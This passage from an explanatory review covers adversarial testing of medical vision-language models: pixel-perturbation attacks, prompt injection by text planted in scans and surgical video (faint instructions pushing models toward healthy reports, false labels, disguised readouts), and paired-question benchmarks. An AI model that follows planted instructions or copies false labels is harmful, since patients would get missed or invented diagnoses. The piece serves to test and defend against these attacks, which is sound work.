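The average score was 0.79 for InternVL, a general open model, and 0.48 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge is instructed to give 0.2 to 0.3 when the medical meaning hasn't changed and 0.4 to 0.6 for a partial or ambiguous success. An average of 0.48 could therefore come from many ambiguous changes or from a mixture of serious errors and failed attacks, so it doesn't mean that 48% of attacks succeeded.

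The effect was smaller at lower budgets. At 4/255, Gemini scored 0.33 and MedVLM-R1, a medical model, scored 0.25, close to what the judge should give when nothing important has changed. Two answers to the same clean image can also differ, so a tester using this kind of judge should first score pairs of clean answers and count only the increase above that level as an effect of the attack.

A very low score can also be misleading, because the score measures whether an attack produces a believable false report, not whether the model remains accurate. An older attack, FOA-Attack, scored only 0.07 against GPT-5. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 0 to 0.1 for answers that change the type of scan or add unrelated medical information. FOA-Attack may therefore have disrupted GPT-5's answers so badly that the judge counted the attack as a failure.

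In Ghosh and colleagues' human study, medical interns rated how well the altered images preserved quality. The average was 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant noticeable changes that still left the image interpretable and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. This doesn't fully support the paper's description of the changes as imperceptible. The paper's table of ultrasound results also labels the GPT-5 column "(predicted)", so it's unclear whether those figures are measurements. The evidence for an effect on the open general models is much stronger than the evidence for reliable, invisible attacks on GPT-5.

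### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

For GPT-5, Shiroshima and Takemoto report that 44% of attacks succeeded, while Ghosh and colleagues report an average rating of 0.48. These figures aren't directly comparable. Other studies use other measures. For example, *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports accuracy on clean images and under PGD.

| Study | Attacker's access | What the main number measures |
|---|---|---|
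| Shiroshima and Takemoto | MedGemma's weights, or substitute models | Share of attacks that succeeded on cancer cases |
| *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* | Next-token scores | Share of initially correct multiple-choice answers that changed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Substitute models | Average rating of how far the written findings changed |
| Budathoki and Dhakal | CLIPSeg's weights | Overlap between the model's outline and the correct one |
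| *SafeMed-R1* | Gradients for PGD | Share of questions answered correctly under attack |

These results wouldn't be comparable even if they were converted to percentages. A model can keep its multiple-choice answer while its written report changes in several places. Some studies let the attacker choose any error, while others require a believable false diagnosis.

Even with the same measure, the details of the attack can change the result. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) tested general VLMs and changed only the point from which existing attacks began their search. The new start raised the average success rate of one attack, MAttackV2, from 50.5% to 65.8%, and that of another, PRAFAttack, from 61.6% to 69.0%. PRAFAttack did better when both attacks used their usual starts and when both used the new one, but MAttackV2 would have ranked first if it alone had received the new start.

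Studies can also differ in how they limit changes to the image. In *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) limited changes by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, instead of by the largest change to any pixel. The two measures have no fixed conversion. They also combined ratings from two judge models using z-scores, which express how far each result lies from a group's average. A tested model's z-score can therefore change when the group changes, even if its answers stay the same.

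Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies, provided that the study tests every model on the same images with an equally strong attack. The results still apply only to that attack. To help a buyer choose between models, a tester should run the same tests on all of them rather than collect success rates from different papers.

### Whether medical images are easier to attack

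Ma and colleagues concluded in 2019 that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. They trained classifiers on retinal images, chest X-rays and skin images, then attacked the classifiers with a budget of 1/255. PGD reduced accuracy from 91% to 0% on the retinal images, from 94% to 0% on the X-rays, and from 88% to 0.4% on the skin images. According to the paper, attacks on ordinary photographs often need a budget above 8/255.

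That comparison used two different kinds of attack. The figure for natural images came from another paper's targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen label, while Ma and colleagues accepted any error. Their main tests had only two classes, so any error reversed the diagnosis. Some photographs are also easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a classifier's label for an ordinary photograph by altering each pixel value by about one grey level.

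The chest X-ray classifier was also weaker than its 94% accuracy suggests, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 61%. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and guessing gives 50%. High accuracy with such a low AUC suggests that most of the images belonged to one class and that the model had learned little about the disease. An attack on this classifier therefore provides little evidence of how hard it would be to mislead a good one.

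Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for their result. One is that medical images contain complex textures, which may give an attacker more sensitive areas to change. The other, which they thought was more important, is that developers often use large networks, designed for varied photographs, on much simpler medical tasks. In their plots, the loss rose far more sharply around medical images than around photographs. Both explanations concern classifiers trained for a single task, and it's unclear whether they apply to a VLM trained on many kinds of images and questions.

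The same study found that PGD reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 0.6% with a budget of only 0.3/255. This is less than half a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would normally erase the changes. The result shows how sensitive the classifier was, but someone uploading a JPEG couldn't exploit it.

An X-ray has a single grey value at each pixel, which software usually copies into the red, green and blue channels, so an attacker who alters the grey original has to change all three channels together. In the linear example, if the weights' signs are random, this restriction halves the largest possible change in the score, because weights with opposite signs partly cancel out. The ICML study also found that attacks on real models worked better when they could change colour than when they were limited to brightness.

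Budathoki and Dhakal found the largest losses on greyscale ultrasound and suggested that colour images are safer because an attack on one channel leaves information in the other two. This explanation is doubtful because PGD can change all three channels at once. The model also had to outline different structures in the ultrasound and colour images, and PGD appears to have failed on the skin photographs. The ICML result is better evidence about colour because it concerns the restriction on the attack itself.

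Medical models without defences are clearly easy to attack when the attacker has the weights. None of these studies shows that medical images make a VLM more vulnerable than photographs do. A fair test would use the same VLM for both, with the same attack and budget, the same number of answer options, and questions that the model answers equally well on clean images.

### What a report of an attack must state

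A perturbation budget can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the pixel values and the stage at which the attacker adds the perturbation. A report should also include results for several budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every image, because if the success rate levels off before then, the attack may be faulty.

Readers also need the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and the number of restarts. If doubling the steps raises the success rate, the original attack was too short and underestimated the danger. In the MedFocusLeak study, the combined score for attack success and image similarity kept rising as the steps increased from 100 to 300, so a longer attack might have done more damage.

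A tester who runs several attacks should combine the results image by image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, its robust accuracy is zero, although testing with either attack alone would give 50%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines different methods in this way. Running several almost identical versions of PGD adds much less than running different methods.

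Many VLMs choose their words partly at random, so the perturbation may not be the cause of a single wrong answer. For models with random outputs, the AutoAttack paper measured accuracy five times on the same altered images. VLM testers can do the same, and should also repeat the questions on clean images to see how often the answers change without an attack.

Finally, a report must give the clean accuracy and the denominator of the attack success rate. A low rate may only mean that the model ignores the image, since a model that always answers "yes" will do so however the pixels change. With both numbers, readers can convert between success rate and robust accuracy.

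An adequate summary of an invented test might read: "We tested 500 yes/no questions, half with the answer 'yes'. Clean accuracy was 80%. After converting the images to 8 bits, we added perturbations of up to 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD with 100 steps of 1/255 and five random restarts changed 300 of the 400 correct answers, a success rate of 75%. Robust accuracy was 20%, counting as errors the 100 questions that the model had already answered wrongly. Doubling the number of steps changed no further answers, and random noise of the same size changed four."

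## Testing with instructions placed in the image and with reworded prompts

A few words typed onto a scan can change a VLM's answer, so an attacker may not need to compute a perturbation. Anyone with an image editor can add the words, without access to the model's weights. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), which studied general models, found that this method takes little computing power and has advantages over gradient-based attacks on large models.

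### Why words in an image can change the answer

VLMs can read text in images such as charts, forms and screenshots. A generative model processes the image tokens and the user's question as one sequence. Markers may show where the image begins and ends, but they don't stop the model from acting on words inside it. Because the language model is trained to follow instructions, it can follow one planted in the image instead of answering the user's question.

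Contrastive models don't follow instructions, but planted text affects them too. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, added short diagnostic phrases to photographs of skin lesions and measured how the image embedding moved. If Δe is that movement and g(p) is the text encoder's embedding of the planted phrase p, their score is

$$\cos(\Delta e,\,g(p)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\cos(\Delta e,\,g(c))$$

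where C is a set of control phrases of similar length but unrelated meaning. Before computing it, they removed the average offset between image and text embeddings. A score of zero means that the image moved no closer to the planted phrase than to the controls. BiomedCLIP scored 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. Blurring and compression moved its embedding almost as far but scored only 0.02, so the encoder was responding to what the words meant.

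The words also have to remain legible after the image is resized. In the same study, the effect rose steeply as the letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels tall at the encoder's input size of 224 × 224 pixels. MedGemma's software shrinks a radiograph 3,000 pixels tall by a factor of about 3.3, so letters 20 pixels tall would shrink to about 6. MedGemma may need letters of a different size, but a tester who finds no effect should check that the text was still legible after resizing.

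Many papers use "prompt injection" for false statements as well as for instructions. A model that repeats a false label has relied on the text more than the image, which is a different failure from following an instruction planted by someone who shouldn't be directing the model. Training a model to ignore instructions in images might therefore not stop it from repeating false labels.

### Hidden instructions on cancer images

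*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general models in the summer of 2024 on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. Each model had to describe the image and list any abnormalities. A planted instruction steered the model towards a healthy report, and appeared in the written prompt, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation.

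The paper reports 594 attacks, but the numbers it gives with the miss rates add up to 509. A miss means the model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with it | Estimated share of detected cancers that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

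The last column assumes that the models still missed every cancer they had missed without the attack. Clusmann and colleagues instead define attack success as the rise in the miss rate, which gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. GPT-4o looks more vulnerable by that measure, but Reka Core had detected fewer cancers without the attack.

The researchers also varied how visible the text was. The low-contrast version put dark grey letters on a nearly black background, only 17 grey levels darker, in blank space beside the medical image. Low-contrast text and small text worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 58% to 33% and Claude 3 Opus's from 69% to 14%, below its rate without any attack. The paper describes the faint and small text as not obvious to human observers but reports no test in which readers looked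 for it.

Like the prompt injection tests by Shiroshima and Takemoto, the study included only cancer patients, so it didn't test for false alarms. It also had no version with harmless text. Distraction by the extra text might explain a few of the misses, but probably not a rise from 22% to 89%.

### False readouts in surgical video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (February 2026) used video rather than still images. Their 100 clips, most of them 30 seconds long, covered eight tasks, including finding sponges, needles and specimen bags left in the abdomen, detecting bleeding and polyps, and rating the surgeon's skill.

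In the corner of the image, they added text that looked like the status line of an automatic detection system and showed a false result. The text contained no instructions. In a separate condition, they added a false sentence to the written question. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | No attack | False sentence in question | Overlay in first frame only | Last frame only | First half of clip | Whole clip |
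|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |

Qwen lost more accuracy than OpenAI's o4-mini-high when the overlay ran throughout the clip, although the paper's abstract calls o4-mini-high the most vulnerable. Qwen's figures exclude the 7% of its outputs that it censored.

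A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, yet an overlay in only the first frame lowered o4-mini-high's score by more than 20 points, probably because models process only a small sample of frames. If a model samples ten, including the first, the overlay appears in a tenth of the frames it processes.

Zhang and colleagues tested overlays that gave false information about bleeding. On clips without bleeding, an overlay reporting it cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. On clips with bleeding, both models scored 100% without an overlay, but an overlay reporting no bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 77% and Qwen's to 42%.

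Text disguised as an equipment readout was as effective as the obvious overlay on o4-mini-high, but less effective on the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 93% with the disguised text, which is two wrong answers out of 30 (ten clips, three runs each). The paper's conclusion that disguised text caused clinically relevant declines in all the models is therefore too strong.

The researchers also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a final answer. The overlay made these intermediate answers worse too, and the paper concludes that it disrupts perception rather than only the final decision. But a model might take "no bleeding" from the overlay first and then generate details to match, so the worse intermediate answers don't establish that perception was disrupted. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67%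 but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests some progress at one developer. The oncology and surgical studies share no models in their attack results, and their tasks and planted texts differ, so we can't use them to tell whether models in general became safer between 2024 and 2026.

### When one word decides the diagnosis

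Newer models can fail even more completely. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (*AI in Dermato-Oncology*, April 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. When they wrote a one-word wrong diagnosis in small letters in a corner of each image, accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. Putting the word in the file's metadata instead, which left the picture unchanged, had almost the same effect.

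These scores are far below the 50% chance baseline because the word on each image was the wrong answer. A model that always copied it would score zero. If the researchers had put the same word on all 52 images, copying it would have scored 50%.

This attacker has to know each patient's true diagnosis, and Güler and colleagues present their result as a worst case. An attacker without that knowledge could label every image harmless. Among 1,000 lesions including 50 melanomas, a model that copied the label would be right 95% of the time and miss every melanoma. A successful attack could therefore raise overall accuracy, so a tester has to report results for diseased and healthy patients separately.

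The models also did poorly at the task without an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. A model that can barely tell the lesions apart may rely more on a label than a more accurate model would, and the bleeding results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that explanation. The attack could still cause harm, because people upload such images to general chatbots.

Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, tested ten models on a larger set of 600 brain MRI studies. When they added a visible false report, all ten models diagnosed a tumour in every healthy brain. Text that human reviewers couldn't see raised the median false-positive rate to 84%, from roughly 41% on clean images.

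Misleading text can also reach a model without an attacker, because pathologists often write on glass slides. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on an average of 18% of slides at five German institutions. About two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. The researchers gave three models from 2024 the same 42 slides with a correct label, a false label or no label. All three models scored 0% with false labels and between 84% and 100% with correct ones. Two of them scored far lower on unlabelled slides than on correctly labelled ones. A high score on slides assumed to be clean may therefore only reflect answers written on them.

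### Reworded questions

Clinicians make typing errors and use shorthand, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on perfectly written questions. In *When Minor Edits Matter*, Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite multiple-choice questions about ultrasound images as a busy clinician might write them. Some versions had small edits such as typos, while others were vaguer or more conversational. The researchers found weaknesses in current medical VLMs. They also examined whether a more capable rewriting model produced more successful attacks, and how attack success related to the VLM's confidence.

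Searching for harmful wordings gives a higher failure rate than ordinary use does. If each of ten rewordings independently has a 5% chance of changing the model's answer, at least one will change the answer to about 40% of the questions. A test report should give both the 5% rate that a typical user would experience and the 40% rate that someone could achieve by trying all ten.

A clinician should also check that each rewritten question still has the same correct answer. A typo rarely changes the correct answer, but a vague request may leave out which organ or side the user means, so a different answer could be reasonable.

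A model may give the same answer to reworded prompts only because it ignores the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore classify each answer by whether it stays the same across rewordings and whether it changes when they remove the image. A yes/no answer can stay the same without the image by luck, so the image-removal test needs many questions.

False information in the question does more harm than untidy wording. *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* found that medical models tend to follow the clinical information a user supplies, whether or not it is accurate. This is consistent with the surgical results, in which one false sentence in the question lowered accuracy by 35 to 49 points. A doctor who mentions a mistaken suspicion could unintentionally cause the same error.

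### How to build the test

A tester should choose images that the model reads well without added text, half showing the disease and half not, and then make several versions of each image.

| Version | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | Clean accuracy |
| Harmless text of the same length, size, position and contrast | Whether any writing distracts the model or covers anatomy |
| Correct label | Whether the model copies a label that helps |
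| False label | Whether the model copies a label that contradicts the image |
| Planted instruction | Whether the model obeys someone other than its user |

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly on unaltered images, 156 with harmless text and 60 with false labels. The presence of text then accounts for a net loss of four correct answers, and the meaning of the false labels for another 96. Paul and colleagues included a matched harmless version, which didn't move the embedding towards a diagnosis. They report this control's effect only on the embedding, so a tester should also record the model's final answers.

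Tests should place the text in several positions, because the software around a model can remove or enlarge it. Paul and colleagues tested a system that retrieved similar cases with BiomedCLIP before a VLM gave the diagnosis. When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before retrieval, text on the lesion misled both retrieval and the VLM in 55% of cases. Without cropping, it misled both in 35% of cases, because the text shrank too much for BiomedCLIP to read reliably. Text in the margin misled both in at most 9% of cases, with or without cropping.

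The complete system also did worse under attack than the VLM alone. On clean images, the system's average accuracy across cancers and non-cancers was 77%, compared with 74% for the VLM. With planted text on the lesion, the system with cropping scored 25% and the VLM alone scored 38%. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use.

Each image needs several runs, as in a pixel attack, but the tester should count images rather than runs. Güler and colleagues ran each image three times, took the majority answer, and counted only the images on which planted text changed the result from right to wrong or the reverse. With a visible word planted, GPT-5.4's answer changed from right to wrong on 30 images and from wrong to right on one. If the word had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 100 million. Checking that the runs agree does not protect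 against the attack, because the attacked models repeated their wrong answers at least 98% of the time.

The scoring rule needs to cover answers that are neither right nor wrong. Clusmann and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if the model said it was leaving out abnormalities because of an instruction, since that would alert the reader. Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that refuses hasn't given a false diagnosis but hasn't helped either. If a tester claims the text is hidden, clinicians who don't know about the attack should look at the altered images and say whether they notice anything unusual.

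## Testing with paired questions and paired images

A paired test uses unaltered images and gives a model credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. The claim that medical VLMs do "worse than random" comes mainly from two such tests, ProbMed and MediConfusion. Most of their published scores are for models from 2024 or earlier.

### Asking about a real finding and an invented one

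Yan, He and colleagues (2024) introduced ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes/no questions about 6,303 images, in *Worse than Random?*. Half of the images are chest X-rays, and the rest are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest and spine. The questions cover five categories: the type of scan, the organ, whether anything is abnormal, which condition or finding is present, and where it is.

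Most of the images (4,543) come from published medical articles, and GPT-4 extracted the abnormalities and their positions from the captions. The other 1,760 are chest X-rays from a public collection, half of them healthy. The abnormal ones have boxes drawn around the disease, and software turned these boxes into descriptions, such as which side of the chest the disease is on. For each question about a true detail, the researchers added one about a false detail chosen at random. For example, if a caption reports fluid around the left lung, the model might be asked whether there is fluid around the lung and whether there is a collapsed lung.

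A medical postdoc and a medical graduate student checked 1,090 of the questions and found 97.79% correct. Errors at that rate can't explain very low scores, because they would make a perfect reader fail only about 4% of two-question pairs. Captions can also leave out findings, so a "false" finding chosen at random may be in the image. A reviewer would notice this only by reading the image.

ProbMed reports individual accuracy and a second score, called category accuracy here, which counts an image as correct in a category only if the model answers every question in that category correctly. Category accuracy is stricter than pair accuracy when an image has several findings.

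| Model | Individual accuracy | Category accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.31% | 55.60% |
| GPT-4V | 75.70% | 55.28% |
| Gemini Pro | 75.08% | 55.08% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 68.41% | 40.19% |
| RadFM | 67.70% | 41.00% |
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 52.26% | 17.90% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 32.13% |

The twelve models' scores fell by an average of 27.78 percentage points under the stricter rule. Random guessing also loses about 18 points, so part of this fall comes from the rule itself. GPT-4o lost 20.71 points, only slightly more than guessing. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of a model's unreliability, and it is better to compare the score under the stricter rule with the chance baseline for that rule.

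Older accounts give a different average drop in accuracy. VentureBeat's *Embarrassingly simple probe finds AI in medical image diagnosis worse than random*, which covered the paper's first version, reports 42%. It also calls the added questions "slight perturbations", which could suggest that the researchers altered the images.

### Where the models did worse than guessing

The results by category show which part of the headline is right.

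| Category accuracy | Type of scan | Organ | Abnormality | Condition or finding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 25.00% | 50.00% | 35.67% | 36.48% |
| GPT-4o | 97.42% | 69.46% | 61.79% | 29.30% | 24.06% |
| GPT-4V | 92.51% | 71.73% | 53.30% | 35.19% | 22.40% |
| Gemini Pro | 96.47% | 75.69% | 62.59% | 27.93% | 17.54% |
| CheXagent | 37.25% | 33.95% | 73.31% | 28.52% | 7.48% |
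| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 56.14% | 67.87% | 49.15% | 21.91% | 11.63% |

All twelve models scored below chance on questions about conditions and on questions about positions. Overall, seven of the twelve scored above chance, GPT-4o by more than 23 points. Yan and colleagues still write in the abstract of the version they published in 2025 that the top models do worse than guessing on "specialized diagnostic questions". That is true of conditions and positions, but they also class abnormality as a specialised category, and all three top models beat guessing on it.

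The overall score has the opposite weakness, because much of GPT-4o's 55.60% comes from recognising the type of scan and the organ, which a clinician already knows. The last three columns are more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a model can find disease.

The baselines for conditions and positions are above 25% because some images have only one question in those categories, and random guessing gets half of these single questions right. Anyone building a similar set has to calculate the baseline from the number of questions per image instead of assuming 25%.

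A model can also score below chance while answering most individual questions correctly. On brain CT, GPT-4o answered 64.83% of individual questions about position correctly, well above 50%, but its category accuracy was only 26.31%, against a baseline of 35.01%. This can happen when a model's errors are spread across many images, with one wrong answer for each.

CheXagent, a medical model trained only on chest X-rays, was the best at spotting abnormalities. ProbMed suits it because half of the images are chest X-rays. The paper suggests that CheXagent's knowledge also transferred to other chest scans, since it identified conditions more accurately in the chest than in other organs, by 4 points on CT and 3 on MRI. But ProbMed has only 40 chest MRI images, so 3 points is about one image.

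### Which errors the models made

Yan and colleagues examined the errors of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro at each step of a diagnosis, in order, testing each step only on images where the model had got the earlier steps right. At the condition step, GPT-4V got 36.9% of cases right. In 52% of its errors it denied a real finding, in 42% it accepted an invented one, and in the rest it refused to answer. Accepting invented findings made up a larger share of Gemini Pro's errors, at 60% for the condition step and 77% for the position step.

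In a clinic, Gemini Pro would therefore more often confirm a doctor's mistaken suspicion, while GPT-4V would also dismiss many correct ones. The 2024 paper's figures for GPT-4V at the position step are unusable. They are identical to Gemini Pro's at the condition step, probably because somebody copied the wrong column.

ProbMed counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a random guesser never refuses, so a model that often refuses can score below chance without giving many false answers. Refusals made up about a third of GPT-4V's errors when it had to say whether an image was abnormal.

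To show that existing benchmarks also need paired questions, the researchers took 118 questions with the answer "yes" from VQA-RAD, an older radiology test, and wrote a counterpart to each by hand with the answer "no". GPT-4o answered both questions correctly in 55.08% of these pairs, Gemini Pro in 44.91% and GPT-4V in 33.89%, all above the 25% baseline. Five of the twelve models scored below the baseline, including LLaVA-Med v1, which answered both questions correctly in only four pairs (3.38%).

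The results for LLaVA-v1, a general open model, show why the pairs are needed. It answered 62.28% of the single VQA-RAD questions correctly, more than GPT-4V did. Its scores on single questions and on pairs imply that it got both answers right in 30 pairs, exactly one right in 87 and neither right in one. In those 87, it most likely gave the same answer to both questions.

In another experiment, five open models and GPT-4o had to describe the ProbMed image before answering. The average score rose by 6.51 points, although GPT-4o's fell by 3.55. LLaVA-Med v1.5 improved from 40.19% to 54.55%, almost matching GPT-4o. When the open models used GPT-4o's descriptions instead of their own, they gained 9.44 points on average.

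The paper concludes that poor visual understanding is the main limitation of the open models. The gain for LLaVA-Med v1.5 suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A model's own description can't contain anything the model hadn't extracted from the image, so LLaVA-Med v1.5 already had some of the relevant information but didn't use it when answering "yes" or "no" directly.

### Asking one question about two images

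ProbMed's paired questions differ in wording, so a model could get some of them right by knowing which conditions are common. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by asking the same question, with the same two answer options, about two images that have different right answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text therefore gets no pairs right. One question is whether an abnormality is bright or dark on a T2-weighted MRI scan, a type of scan on which fluid looks bright.

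The images come from ROCO, a collection of about 80,000 radiology images with captions from medical articles. The researchers sampled pairs at random and measured the similarity of each pair with two encoders, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2, the second of which was trained on images alone. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 with BiomedCLIP and at most 0.75 with DINOv2. The images in each pair therefore look clearly different but have nearly the same BiomedCLIP embedding, which suggests that BiomedCLIP has lost some of the detail that separates them.

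GPT-4 then wrote a question for each pair based on its two captions. A radiologist scored every question from 1 to 10 for correctness, relevance and language, rejected any pair with a score below 5, and revised the wording of the rest. The final test has 352 questions in 176 pairs.

This selection is similar to a transfer attack, except that the researchers searched for existing images that cause errors instead of creating them. The selection makes MediConfusion a good test of whether a model confuses the same images as BiomedCLIP. But the scores don't measure how often a model will confuse scans from two of a hospital's patients, since most pairs of scans would not pass the filter.

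| Model | Pair accuracy | Same-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55% | 67.05% |
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 50.00% |
| o1 | 21.59% | 72.99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.89% | 58.52% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 75.00% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 16.48% | 75.57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.52% | 84.09% |
| RadFM | 5.68% | 85.80% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1.14% | 97.16% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash does not score below random guessing, although the abstract says that all available models do. The claim was true of earlier results from the University of Southern California, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model.

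With only 176 pairs, luck has a large effect. Someone who guessed every answer would usually get between 33 and 55 pairs right (19% to 31%). Gemini 2.0 Flash, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o all fall within that range, so their pair accuracy alone doesn't show that any of them is better or worse than guessing. Sepehri and colleagues' conference slides give 24.43% for o1 and 28.41% for Gemini 2, which differ from the paper's figures by five pairs and two pairs respectively.

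The same-answer rates are much stronger evidence. A guesser would give the same answer to both images in about half the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in three-quarters of them. It gave different answers in the other 44 pairs, and both answers were correct in 33 of those. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to tell the images apart, but it rarely changed its answer.

Med-Flamingo is missing from the table because its figures contradict each other. The paper reports a pair accuracy of 4.55% and a same-answer rate of 98.30% under the same scoring method. A model that gave different answers in only 1.7% of pairs can't have got both answers right in 4.55% of them. Readers can check other paired tests the same way, because the two percentages can't add up to more than 100 when every pair has valid answers.

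The three medical models did worse than the best general ones, even though their training data included the images and captions the researchers used to build the test. Part of the difference may come from the answer format. LLaVA-Med got only 23.58% of single questions right when asked to choose a letter. This is far below 50% and suggests that many of its answers were unusable. The researchers therefore scored open models in up to four ways, including by comparing the probability of each answer, and reported the best result. The best method raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on single questions to 49.72%, but its pair accuracy was still only 1.14%, which a format problem can't explain.

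### What confused the models

The MediConfusion paper lists four kinds of difference that models tend to miss:

- normal or unusual but healthy anatomy versus disease, such as a correctly aligned versus a dislocated joint at the top of the spine
- how bright a lesion is on MRI, which helps to distinguish a solid mass from a fluid-filled cyst
- conditions of the blood vessels, such as an aneurysm versus a normal vessel, or a completely blocked coronary artery versus a narrowed one
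- medical devices, such as whether a stent or guidewire is present.

This list is useful for choosing test cases, but it is weak evidence about which patterns models get wrong most often. GPT-4 produced the list by summarising the differences that the benchmark's questions were designed to test, and a radiologist then corrected it. The paper doesn't report an error rate for each pattern, so a pattern could be on the list only because many of the questions are about it.

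Some questions may also be harder than they should be. The slides include one about the cause of severe spinal cord compression, with the options "anterior subluxation of C1 vertebra relative to C2" and "C1-C2 instability". A subluxation, or partial dislocation, between these two vertebrae is a form of instability, so a model could reasonably give the same answer for both images. The main results don't include radiologists' scores, which would have shown how many such questions there are.

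The results by body area are even less certain than the overall scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 42.86% on nuclear medicine, the highest score in any area. Every model's score there is a multiple of one-seventh, so Gemini probably got three of seven pairs right. Its 39.73% on blood vessels is better evidence that it can sometimes do the task, because that score is probably based on about 73 pairs.

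In one case, the answer was written on the image beside an arrow. The commercial models and two of the general open models consistently answered correctly, while none of the medical models did. As with the labelled pathology slides, a correct answer only shows that the model can read text. Arrows without words did not provide a similar benefit.

### Whether newer models beat chance

There appear to be no published ProbMed scores for models newer than GPT-4o, so that test does not yet show whether newer models still fail on questions about conditions and positions. The most recent MediConfusion scores are in *DoubleTake*, for which Patel and Patel (2026) tested older models with a new procedure.

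The procedure first finds three other images in ROCO, one very similar to the image in question and two less similar for contrast. The model compares the original image with each of the three, and each time it outputs an answer and a confidence level. Software adds up these votes, weighted by confidence. If the two images in a pair get the same answer, or if the votes are close, the model is given both images together and can revise its answers. It can also decline to answer.

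| Model | Pair accuracy, asked directly | Pair accuracy, new procedure | Same-answer rate, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 27.84% | 49.43% |
| o1 | 21.69% | 32.95% | 42.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 29.55% | 43.75% | 36.93% |

The o1 and Gemini scores are higher than guessing on single images would normally produce, but the comparison isn't fair, because looking at both images together gives extra information. The right answers in a pair always differ, so someone who knew this could get half of the pairs right by guessing. The procedure doesn't force the answers to differ, but it asks the model to reconsider when they are the same. Its chance baseline is therefore between 25% and 50%, and 43.75% is within that range.

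When Patel and Patel removed the step that shows both images, Gemini's score fell to 27.84%, slightly below the 29.55% it scored when asked directly. The reference images and voting therefore didn't improve the score on their own. A clinic couldn't use the two-image step, because a patient's scan isn't paired with another image that needs the opposite answer.

It's also unclear whether the comparison uses the same Gemini model throughout. Patel and Patel call it Gemini 2.0 Pro, but all three of their figures for asking it directly are identical to those Sepehri and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If Patel and Patel took these figures from the earlier paper and ran their procedure on the Pro model, some of the improvement could come from the change of model.

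Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model with a published score above 25% on MediConfusion as originally designed, and the margin is small enough to be luck.

### Questions that favour "yes"

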